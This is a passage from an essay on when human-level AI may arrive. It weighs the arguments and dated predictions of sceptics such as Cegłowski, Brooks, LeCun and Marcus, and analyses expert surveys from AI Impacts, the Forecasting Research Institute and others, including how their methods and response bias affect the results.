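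The surge will also probably end gradually, not all at once as in the table. Growth in capital expenditure will probably fall over several years, and chips already in data centres will keep working. A gradual slowdown would spread the arrival dates more evenly, with a less sharp divide between "soon" and "much later".

Finally, AI could extend the surge, either by earning enough to pay for it or by doing AI research itself. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the second is less likely than many forecasters think, because research needs compute as well as ideas. The newsletter still puts the chance that automated research would bring a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year at about 15%.

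## Why some technologists dismiss near-term AI

Forecasts like Cotra's assume that a developer with enough effective compute could build human-level AI. Many engineers and researchers doubt that this will happen soon, for reasons that would hold even if chips kept improving for ever. They make four different claims:

1. Human-level AI is impossible.
2. It is possible but far off.
3. The present method, which trains large neural networks mostly on text, will not reach it.
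4. Its effects on the economy will take decades, however capable it becomes.

People often conflate different reasons for dismissing near-term AI, but someone can accept one and reject the rest. Even if the present method fails, researchers could find a better one within ten years. A machine could also outthink every scientist next year, but its effects could be so slow that most offices would look much the same in 2035. A safety researcher commenting on Newport's essay *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* agreed that language models won't lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but objected that this was no reason to stop discussing it.

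The best-known sceptics don't claim that human-level AI is impossible. Brooks (2017), a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that it was of course possible in principle, but that people might not be clever enough to build it.

### The worm as a yardstick

In his 2014 talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski used a nematode worm with 302 neurons to illustrate the state of AI. Researchers could simulate the worm's brain on a supercomputer well enough to make it wiggle and react, but not with full fidelity, and nobody knew how to make the virtual worm improve itself. He implied that if researchers couldn't copy 302 neurons, a machine with human intelligence was a fairy tale.

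Three years later, Brooks noted that biologists had known the worm's full wiring, with its 7,000 connections, for about thirty years. Yet the OpenWorm team, which was trying to simulate the animal from the bottom up, did not think it was halfway done.

The main obstacle to simulating the worm was a lack of biological data, not computing power. Updating its 7,000 connections a thousand times a second takes 7 million updates a second. Even if each update took 10,000 operations, a good phone could keep up. The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how it changes, and biologists have to measure that in living animals. The worm example is therefore good evidence that people understand brains poorly, but it doesn't support the argument that a plateau in computing would prevent AI.

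Copying a brain was also the wrong test for near-term AI, because reproducing every quirk of another machine's circuits can take hundreds of times the computing power of the original. Cegłowski's next joke was that computers were barely powerful enough to emulate a Super Nintendo, and he was hardly exaggerating. The 1990 console's processor ran at under 4 MHz, but one of its most accurate emulators needed a PC running at about 3 GHz. A programmer who only wants to play the game can rewrite it for the new machine and avoid nearly all of that extra computation.

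AI researchers likewise trained networks of very simple artificial neurons to produce useful output and mostly ignored how real neurons work. Brooks recounts in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) that these networks had overtaken other methods of labelling images by 2012, two years before Cegłowski's talk.

The rest of Cegłowski's evidence was testimony. He said serious researchers called progress slow and linear, and that the people most afraid of AI had the least experience with it. "Linear" was a fair description, since exponential growth in compute tends to produce steady gains in accuracy. But steady gains can still make useless models useful within a few years.

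The remark about fear was doubtful even then. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had helped write a May 2014 newspaper article warning about superintelligent machines. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### Data, childhood and alchemy

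Cegłowski made a more careful case two years later in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), a talk published on Idle Words. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a machine as intelligent as a person could redesign itself repeatedly until it far surpassed us. This time Cegłowski argued without relying on a plateau, accepting that computers could keep doubling in power for decades before they met a fundamental physical limit, though economics or politics might stop them sooner. He also accepted that no law of physics caps intelligence at the human level.

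Many of his arguments concern what a superintelligence could do to people. One is that a large advantage in intelligence need not bring control, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. Others are more directly about how soon such a machine could exist.

Cegłowski argued that AI was succeeding by training relatively simple networks on huge amounts of data, not through radical advances in algorithms. He inferred that a trained network could not keep adjusting part of itself to become smarter, except by retraining on more data. His point about data was probably the best observation in either talk, and Patel and Han's experiment supports it, since newer training text explained most of the improvement since 2019. But he considered the dependence on data a weakness, while developers saw it as a way to improve AI and collected most of the public web.

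He also argued that an AI would need a childhood. Intelligent animals take years to learn from the world, and an AI would have only humans to learn from, so it would have to develop at a human pace. This turned out to be wrong for knowledge that people have written down. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens within months. A person who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 130,000 years to finish that much text. The argument is much stronger for skills that a machine has to practise with a body.

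Cegłowski's point about civilisation has also lasted better. He said that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip, because the ability belongs to a whole society rather than to individuals. That is a good reason to doubt that a clever program could transform industry over a weekend, but a weaker reason to doubt that the program will exist, since developers can train it on what the society has written.

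He compared the science of mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. Alchemists did careful experiments and asked good questions, but they lacked precise instruments and could not tell which clues mattered. Mercury, for example, fascinated them because it was a liquid metal, though it is not very interesting chemically.

If the comparison is right, nobody can say when the missing discoveries will come, which undermines both confident forecasts of AI in ten years and confident denials. Engineers also sometimes build things before the theory exists. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the science of how they turn heat into work.

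### Allen's complexity brake

In their October 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that machines would surpass all human abilities by 2045. Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, tried to explain why the science would be slow.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. In this argument, developers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch, but understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science. Allen and his co-author, the computer scientist Mark Greaves, instead expected a "complexity brake", writing that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted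 in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011).

A field doesn't slow down as its research gets harder if effort rises with the difficulty. Chip research got harder in a similar way, but the industry kept Moore's law going by using 18 times as many researchers.

In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book in which Kurzweil had already answered such critics. His main answer on complexity is that the size of the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he estimated that the human genome compresses to only 30 to 100 million bytes. He wrote in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that describing the brain's connections takes about a million times as much information. The genome must therefore specify a process, partly random, by which the brain wires itself and then adapts to its surroundings.

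This reply limits the length of the recipe but not the time needed to find it. A hundred million bytes equals about 2.5 million lines of computer code. The recipe is also in a language nobody reads well, and it works only inside a living embryo.

Even so, AI has developed more as Kurzweil described than as Allen did. The program that trains a language model can be very short. nanoGPT, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, uses about 600 lines of code to train a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2, and the training produces 124 million weights that nobody chose or fully understands. Within days of Allen's argument, Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can model systems they don't understand. He expected the model to be built from brain scans, but models trained on text came first.

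Allen and Greaves also argued that AI lacked common sense, such as the ability to infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. One reader, in a discussion titled *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, suspected that once a machine could make that inference, human-level AI would not be far off. Language models have done it easily for years. Sceptics of near-term AI therefore have to argue that the test was too easy.

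Allen died in 2018. The 2045 deadline is still far away, but Kurzweil also expects machines to match people by 2029, a date he repeated in a 2024 book.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks has attached dates to his skeptical predictions and scores them publicly every year. In a 2017 essay, also published in MIT Technology Review as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he describes two errors that especially affect AI forecasts, which are trusting exponential trends to continue and overlooking how slowly people adopt new machines.

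Brooks's example of a failed exponential was the iPod. The largest model held 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 in 2007, a doubling every 15 months. At that rate the 2017 model would have held about 41,000 gigabytes, but the largest iPhone that year held 256. Buyers already had enough room for their music, an example of what Cegłowski called "good enough." Brooks also warned that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had succeeded after thirty years of work, and that nothing guaranteed another such success soon. The warning was reasonable, but ChatGPT was released five years later.

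On adoption, he told Inverse that he regularly saw decades-old equipment in factories, including PCs running Windows 3.0, which Microsoft released in 1990.

Brooks published his dated predictions on January 1, 2018, to "inject some reality" into what he considered irrational exuberance (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2024). The table combines his scores from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) with his summer update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

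| Prediction | His date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| Talking assistant with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Not achieved, by his own score |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo in five major cities in 2025, planning ten in 2026 |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | No demonstration |
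| Robot that carries a package from van to hallway, in use | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open |
| Robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up pretty well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. That assessment is fair for robots and vehicles. But most of his predictions give only an earliest date, so they count as correct if nothing happens before then. Someone who predicted "not before 2030" for every robot on his list would have a perfect record so far.

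He is also generous to himself about language models. He admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing, and he describes them as built on deep networks with many more layers, so they are hard to count as something "beyond" deep learning.

Brooks's list also contains very little about writing, mathematics or programming, where AI has advanced most. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first course. By January 2026 he reported "real progress" in coding assistants, though he called the field narrow. Between those statements, he denied that coding jobs were about to end or that AI would replace scientists (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Neither had happened by late 2026.

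One case of exponential growth did surprise him, because he had not foreseen that hardware could spread so fast. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when he made his predictions, and eight years later the total was 582.

As of 2026, Brooks thinks popular excitement about AI has peaked, and he doubts the next decade's results will repay the investment. He predicts that robot hands will remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036. He expects language models to become useful mainly through added mechanisms that restrict what they can do, because more training doesn't necessarily improve them.

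### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, argues that language models are the wrong kind of system because they learn by predicting text, which leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and touching things.

To support this, he calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the optic nerves, which carry about 2 million bytes a second, over about 16,000 waking hours. The largest language models are trained on roughly the same amount of data in the form of text, but they can't clear a table, which a four-year-old can do.

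The comparison shows how much information text leaves out, but it doesn't show that a machine needs that information for mental work. People blind from birth receive none of those bytes and still reason well. Developers also now train many models on images and video.

LeCun also argues that errors build up. If each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is

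(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *e*, the chance of an error in each token, is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance. The formula is right if no error can be undone. But newer models often notice and correct their mistakes, and they tend to do better on hard problems when allowed thousands of tokens to reason.

In a January 2022 podcast, LeCun predicted that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, OpenAI's models could explain this. LeCun can fairly reply that describing a push is easier than controlling a robot's arm, but he had underestimated how much text contains about the physical world.

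In 2026, Yann LeCun still rejects language models as the route to human-level AI, but he does not rule out near-term AI. He has left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, to start a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict how a scene will change. He has said that human-level AI could be several years to a decade away if this approach works. Headlines that group him with people who think AI is far off are therefore misleading.

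Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues instead that neural networks handle cases that resemble their training examples but fail unpredictably on others, and that reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules. The title of his March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, was wrong as a forecast about capability, because GPT-4 came out a year later and was far more capable than its predecessors.

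His complaint about reliability has held up better. Language models still invent facts, and developers have partly followed his advice by connecting them to calculators, programming tools and proof checkers, which all manipulate symbols by rule. Whether this vindicates him depends on how much credit belongs to the tools and how much to the network that learned to use them.

Marcus still denies in 2026 that any existing model is AGI, and he has stated what would change his mind. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not pass three of five tests by the end of 2029:

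- follow a film and explain what is going on
- do the same with a novel
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

Musk did not take Marcus's bet. AI programs have since converted several long proofs into symbolic form, though not arbitrary ones. Brooks's record on home robots suggests that an AI that can cook is a long way off. AI could pass Marcus's test without learning to cook, so the test is easier to meet than definitions of AI that require physical work.

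### Slow diffusion

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and adopting those products. They argue that adoption can take decades even when laboratory progress is fast, because organisations have to change how they work and satisfy regulators. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned the buildings around many small motors instead of one steam engine.

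Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid demonstration, that software typically takes another 20 or more to spread, and that reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of large-scale use. The first version of Linux dates from 1991, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Brooks heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and Waymo is now licensed to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

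One of Brooks's readers suggested that the cycles are getting shorter, and that generative AI might take ten years instead of fifty. Brooks answered that people in every earlier case had also believed their own time was special. A stronger reason to expect faster adoption this time is that AI spreads through phones, computers and networks that people already have, an advantage that electric motors lacked.

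Revenue is a better test. According to press reports from August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $135 billion, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. That is very fast growth for a new product, but it equals only about 0.2% of the world's wages. If the revenue tripled every year, it would pass 6% of present wages in three years, and Narayanan and Kapoor would look wrong. If it doubled every two years, reaching that level would take nearly ten years.

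Slow adoption could delay human-level AI only indirectly, by depriving AI companies of the customer revenue they need to build their next data centres. Growth in spending could then end before the models reach human level. The main exception to slow adoption is inside the AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research within days because they have no outside customers to persuade.

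### Suspicion of motives

Cegłowski also argued that people should distrust belief in superintelligence because of who holds it. In the 2016 talk he imagined visitors in robes who make an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming. He thought a sensible person would turn them away because everything about them suggests a cult. To him, belief in AI resembled a religion, with a godlike being, several routes to immortality, great urgency and a need for money. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk again in June. Rao (2021), in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, made a psychological version of the argument, saying that clever people overestimate the importance of cleverness.

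Companies that sell AI gain when people believe it is powerful, and perhaps even when people fear it. Sceptics may have commercial motives too. LeCun's company will do better if investors lose faith in language models. Brooks co-founded a company that makes warehouse robots, and in his summer update he compares its robots favourably with Waymo's cars.

A motive is evidence against a claim only if people are more likely to have that motive when the claim is false. Hope of immortality would attract people to AI whether it was ten years away or two hundred, so their hope is almost no evidence about when it will arrive. It is still a reason to check their evidence more strictly.

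Cegłowski's own opening story supports the same conclusion. In 1945 someone asked whether the first atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire, a fear as apocalyptic as any about AI. The physicists at Los Alamos settled the question by calculation, without asking what kind of person would worry about it. Cegłowski could correctly reply that they understood nuclear reactions, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. But the lack of a theory leaves the question about AI open, and the psychology of people who worry about AI can't substitute for that theory.

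### Which predictions failed

The sceptics' clearest failures concern what AI can do with text and code, and their clearest successes concern machines that move.

| Claim | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI progress is slow and linear (Cegłowski, 2014) | Wrong for language and code |
| Programs can't understand a page of code as well as a beginner (Brooks, 2017) | True when he wrote it, no longer true |
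| Text can't teach a model that objects move with a table (LeCun, 2022) | Failed within about a year |
| Deep learning is hitting a wall (Marcus, 2022) | Failed |
| Driverless taxis won't reach 50 big US cities before 2028 (Brooks, 2018) | Almost certain to hold |
| No robot will get around almost any home before 2026 (Brooks, 2018) | Held |
| No human-level AI by 2045 (Allen and Greaves, 2011) | Open |

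Believers in near-term AI have made the opposite mistake of predicting too much too soon. Musk warned in 2014 that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists and want more.

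Part of the explanation is that text and code are easy to collect, and a program can often check its own answers thousands of times an hour. A robot learns from slower and more expensive trials, and a hospital adopting AI has to consider liability and staff as well as accuracy. The sceptics' record therefore deserves much more weight in forecasts of AI that does every job than in forecasts of AI that matches people at mental work.

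Brooks concedes that two predictions he once cited as examples of failed optimism about AI have come true after 37 more years. Marcus's five tests and Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI both have deadlines at the end of 2029.

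## What surveys of experts show

Cegłowski told his audience in 2014 that serious researchers saw AI progress as slow. That is a claim about opinion, so it can be checked against surveys. AI specialists have been answering surveys about human-level AI since at least 2009. The typical answer put it about 30 to 40 years away just before his talk, and about 18 years away by the end of 2024. But the answers also shift by decades with the wording of the question, so surveys are much better evidence of what researchers believe than of when AI will arrive.

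### The survey closest to Cegłowski's talk

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists nine earlier surveys of AI experts. The one closest to Cegłowski's talk is by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who wrote to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 answers. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

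Of those 170 people, 72 had attended conferences on general AI and were presumably keener on the idea than most. A better match for Cegłowski's "serious researchers" is the 29 respondents from the 100 most cited authors in AI. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, 36 years after his talk, so he was right that they did not expect it soon. But half of them saw at least a 10% chance by 2024.

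He was also partly right about fear. The most cited authors were less worried than respondents overall, at least in this small sample, but they still gave a substantial chance, about one in five, that such machines would turn out badly for humanity. Among all respondents, the figure was nearly one in three.

### Four surveys by AI Impacts

The longest series of surveys began two years after the talk. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of the research group AI Impacts ran the first one with three academic colleagues, according to the group's *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). AI Impacts tries to contact everyone who published in the previous year at certain leading venues. It started with NeurIPS and ICML, the main machine learning conferences, and has included six venues since 2023.

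The survey defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is an inherent advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt. This is a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's definition, which refers to "most professions".

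AI Impacts conducted the most recent survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations can be automated |
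|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | – | 2042 | 2098 |

Not everyone saw every question. In 2023, for example, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about occupations.

Until 2022 the forecasts barely moved or moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey, in which newly contacted researchers put the 50% date at 2060. People who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined forecast from 2062 to 2076. AI Impacts had asked about 18 narrower tasks in 2016, and by 2022 and 2023 researchers expected 15 of them later than before.

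The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months, and much of the change was probably a reaction to a breakthrough that researchers had not predicted. The latest date is also uncertain, because another surprise, or a few years without one, could move it again.

These later surveys don't fit well with Cegłowski's remark that the people most afraid of AI had the least experience with it. In 2024, 51% of the published researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Most of them may not think about this risk much, though. Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

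### How thousands of answers become one date

The year 2047 is not the typical respondent's answer. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts fitted a smooth curve to them, known as a gamma distribution. If person *i* gave probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and *p*<sub>3</sub> for the times *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub> and *t*<sub>3</sub>, the fitted curve *F*<sub>*i*</sub> is the one that minimises

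(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *F*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*<sub>1</sub>))² + (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *F*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*<sub>2</sub>))² + (*p*<sub>3</sub> − *F*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*<sub>3</sub>))²

The analysts then averaged everyone's curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

An average like this can describe a view nobody holds. If seven people give an event a 2% chance of happening by 2040 and three give it 95%, the average is about 30%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found roughly this pattern in the 2023 answers about automating all occupations. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080, the answers formed two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty.

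The curves also distort some individual answers, because a gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers and can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned that into 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that match every answer exactly and found that they barely changed the overall result.

The raw answers are easier to interpret. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI reached a given probability, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI within a given number of years. The table shows Adamczewski's figures for 2023.

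| HLMI question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The typical respondent asked for a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the typical respondent asked for a probability gave it only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. AI Impacts assigned the two formats at random, so the format alone must have caused the difference. In the fitted curves, the 50% dates were 17 and 34 years away. Nobody knows which format produces better forecasts, so AI Impacts weights them equally, and 2047 is a compromise between the two.

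The disagreement between people is even larger. The middle 70% of respondents' dates for a 50% chance ran from 2030 to 2073, so most of them must be badly wrong, whatever happens. Averaging many bad guesses can still give a good estimate if the errors are independent and cancel out. AI researchers' errors probably don't cancel very well, because they read the same papers, use the same products, and shifted their forecasts together after ChatGPT.

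### Every task or every occupation

Experts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. This 69-year gap is the best-known oddity in these surveys. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier.

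Grace and colleagues don't know why it comes so much later. They suggest several possible reasons in the preprint of their paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024)):

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made the whole project seem harder.
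- Some people may have imagined physical work only when they thought of occupations.
- Some may have answered when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The respondents' judgement about occupations looks doubtful, given which jobs they expected to be automated last. The largest group of answers (91) fell under "computer and mathematical" work, ahead of science (77) and healthcare (56). Programming and mathematics are among the areas where AI has since advanced fastest. Perhaps people see the difficulties of their own jobs more easily than those of other jobs.

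Respondents also estimated how much of the progress needed to reach human level their own area of AI had made while they worked in it. Extending that rate forward gives a median of 19 years to human level, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. This gives some support to the earlier date, though the projection covers single areas of AI, and the last area to reach human level would take longer.

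Adamczewski thinks analysts should combine the questions about tasks and occupations instead of choosing one. With his preferred method, the combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original method, applied to tasks alone, gives a 20% chance by 2031. He has little confidence in his choice to take the median of the curves instead of the mean. He also found that other people had reported the date for tasks, which was 2047 in the 2023 survey, far more often than the later date for occupations.

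### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions to a panel of experts every month and compares their answers with those of the general public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's members as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The public expects less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts, according to Portfolio.

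The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked about AGI under a demanding definition, which requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median year given for it was 2050 among experts and 2047 among "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

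An expert who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050, and would put even odds some years later. The panel's date is later than AI Impacts' 2042, which is surprising because the panel's definition leaves out physical work. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more.

The panel's questions need careful reading. The institute first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Critics pointed out that the institute had asked the experts what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the best description of 2030. The institute then corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

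### Whether present methods are enough

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American scientific society. Its 2025 panel on the future of AI research received answers from 475 people, mostly academics. Of these respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

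This is strong support for LeCun's and Marcus's doubts about language models, but it isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

A small poll from October 2026 shows how different those two issues can be. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published AI research or contributed to it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for.

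| Is a fundamental breakthrough needed for AGI? | Share | When will AGI exist? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 52.4% | It already does | 22.3% |
| Present methods might be enough | 26.2% | Within 2 years | 24.3% |
| Present methods are enough | 19.4% | In 3 to 5 years | 19.4% |
| | | Never | 3.9% |

Of the experts surveyed, 52.4% thought AGI would need a breakthrough, and 66% thought it already existed or would within five years. Because these shares add up to more than 100%, at least 18% must have held both views. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a breakthrough.

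I would not put much weight on the percentages, since the sample was only 103 people and the definition of AGI was loose enough for a fifth of them to say it already exists. But the overlap suggests that anyone who cites the AAAI result as evidence that AGI is far off would also need to give a reason to think the missing breakthrough will take a long time.

### Who answers

Survey results depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people due to attend a meeting on the risks of advanced AI, and the 59 who let their answers be published gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. They may know more than other researchers, but many of them chose their careers because they expected AI soon.

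A milder form of this problem affects every survey of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that people who doubt the field's potential are less likely to enter it, which would make the forecasts too early. AI Impacts' sample probably also has the opposite bias. AI Impacts recruits people through their publications, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less in the venues it recruits from. These researchers have seen the newest models, so leaving them out may make the forecasts too late.

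Of the people contacted, 85% did not reply in 2023 and 90% did not reply in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that response rates around 10% are normal for surveys this large, and that another big survey of AI researchers had a rate of only 4%. Her group paid respondents $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit out of annoyance.

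These measures limit the bias but don't remove it. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated how large it could be. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, the 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar would represent only about 20% of the field.

The same reasoning works for dates. Half the respondents in 2023 gave HLMI at least a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years. If researchers with that view were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would still make up a quarter of those contacted. The view may therefore be less common than the survey suggests, but the difference in response rates would have to be enormous for it to be a fringe view.

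AI Impacts also found, however, that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and that those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than other respondents. If they had been proportionately represented, the combined date would have been slightly earlier.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2047, but the surveys also asked about narrower tasks, and some of those dates have passed. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts as of March 2023, using the Brier score. If *p* is the probability someone gave to an event, and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is the average of

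(*p* − *o*)²

over all the events. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The researchers' median forecasts scored 0.21 (lower is better), slightly better than always saying 50%. They were not systematically early or late, since Levermore judged that the researchers had expected nine milestones by then and ten had happened. Their score would have been worse if they had put every date 1.5 times as far away (0.26) or 1.5 times as close (0.29). Levermore counted only public achievements, and he had to use judgement to decide whether some milestones had been met.

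Forecasters have greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In 2016, researchers thought AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for American and Canadian students, in about 2050. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts had given an 8.6% chance of this happening by 2025, and superforecasters had given 2.3%.

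Researchers may have been even further off about mathematics. In 2023, they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a $1 million prize. Experts on the institute's panel disagreed widely in 2025. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance of such a solution by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) mentions the September 2026 announcement of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the solution. If it is correct, it came about 24 years earlier than researchers expected in the 2023 survey.

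Other forecasts were too early. In 2016, researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but no robot could by then. This fits the record of the sceptics, whose predictions have been most accurate about robots.

People remember these cases best, so they make the surveys look less accurate than they have been. Levermore's score is fairer because it covers the whole list, but it stops just as progress picked up. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, 2026).

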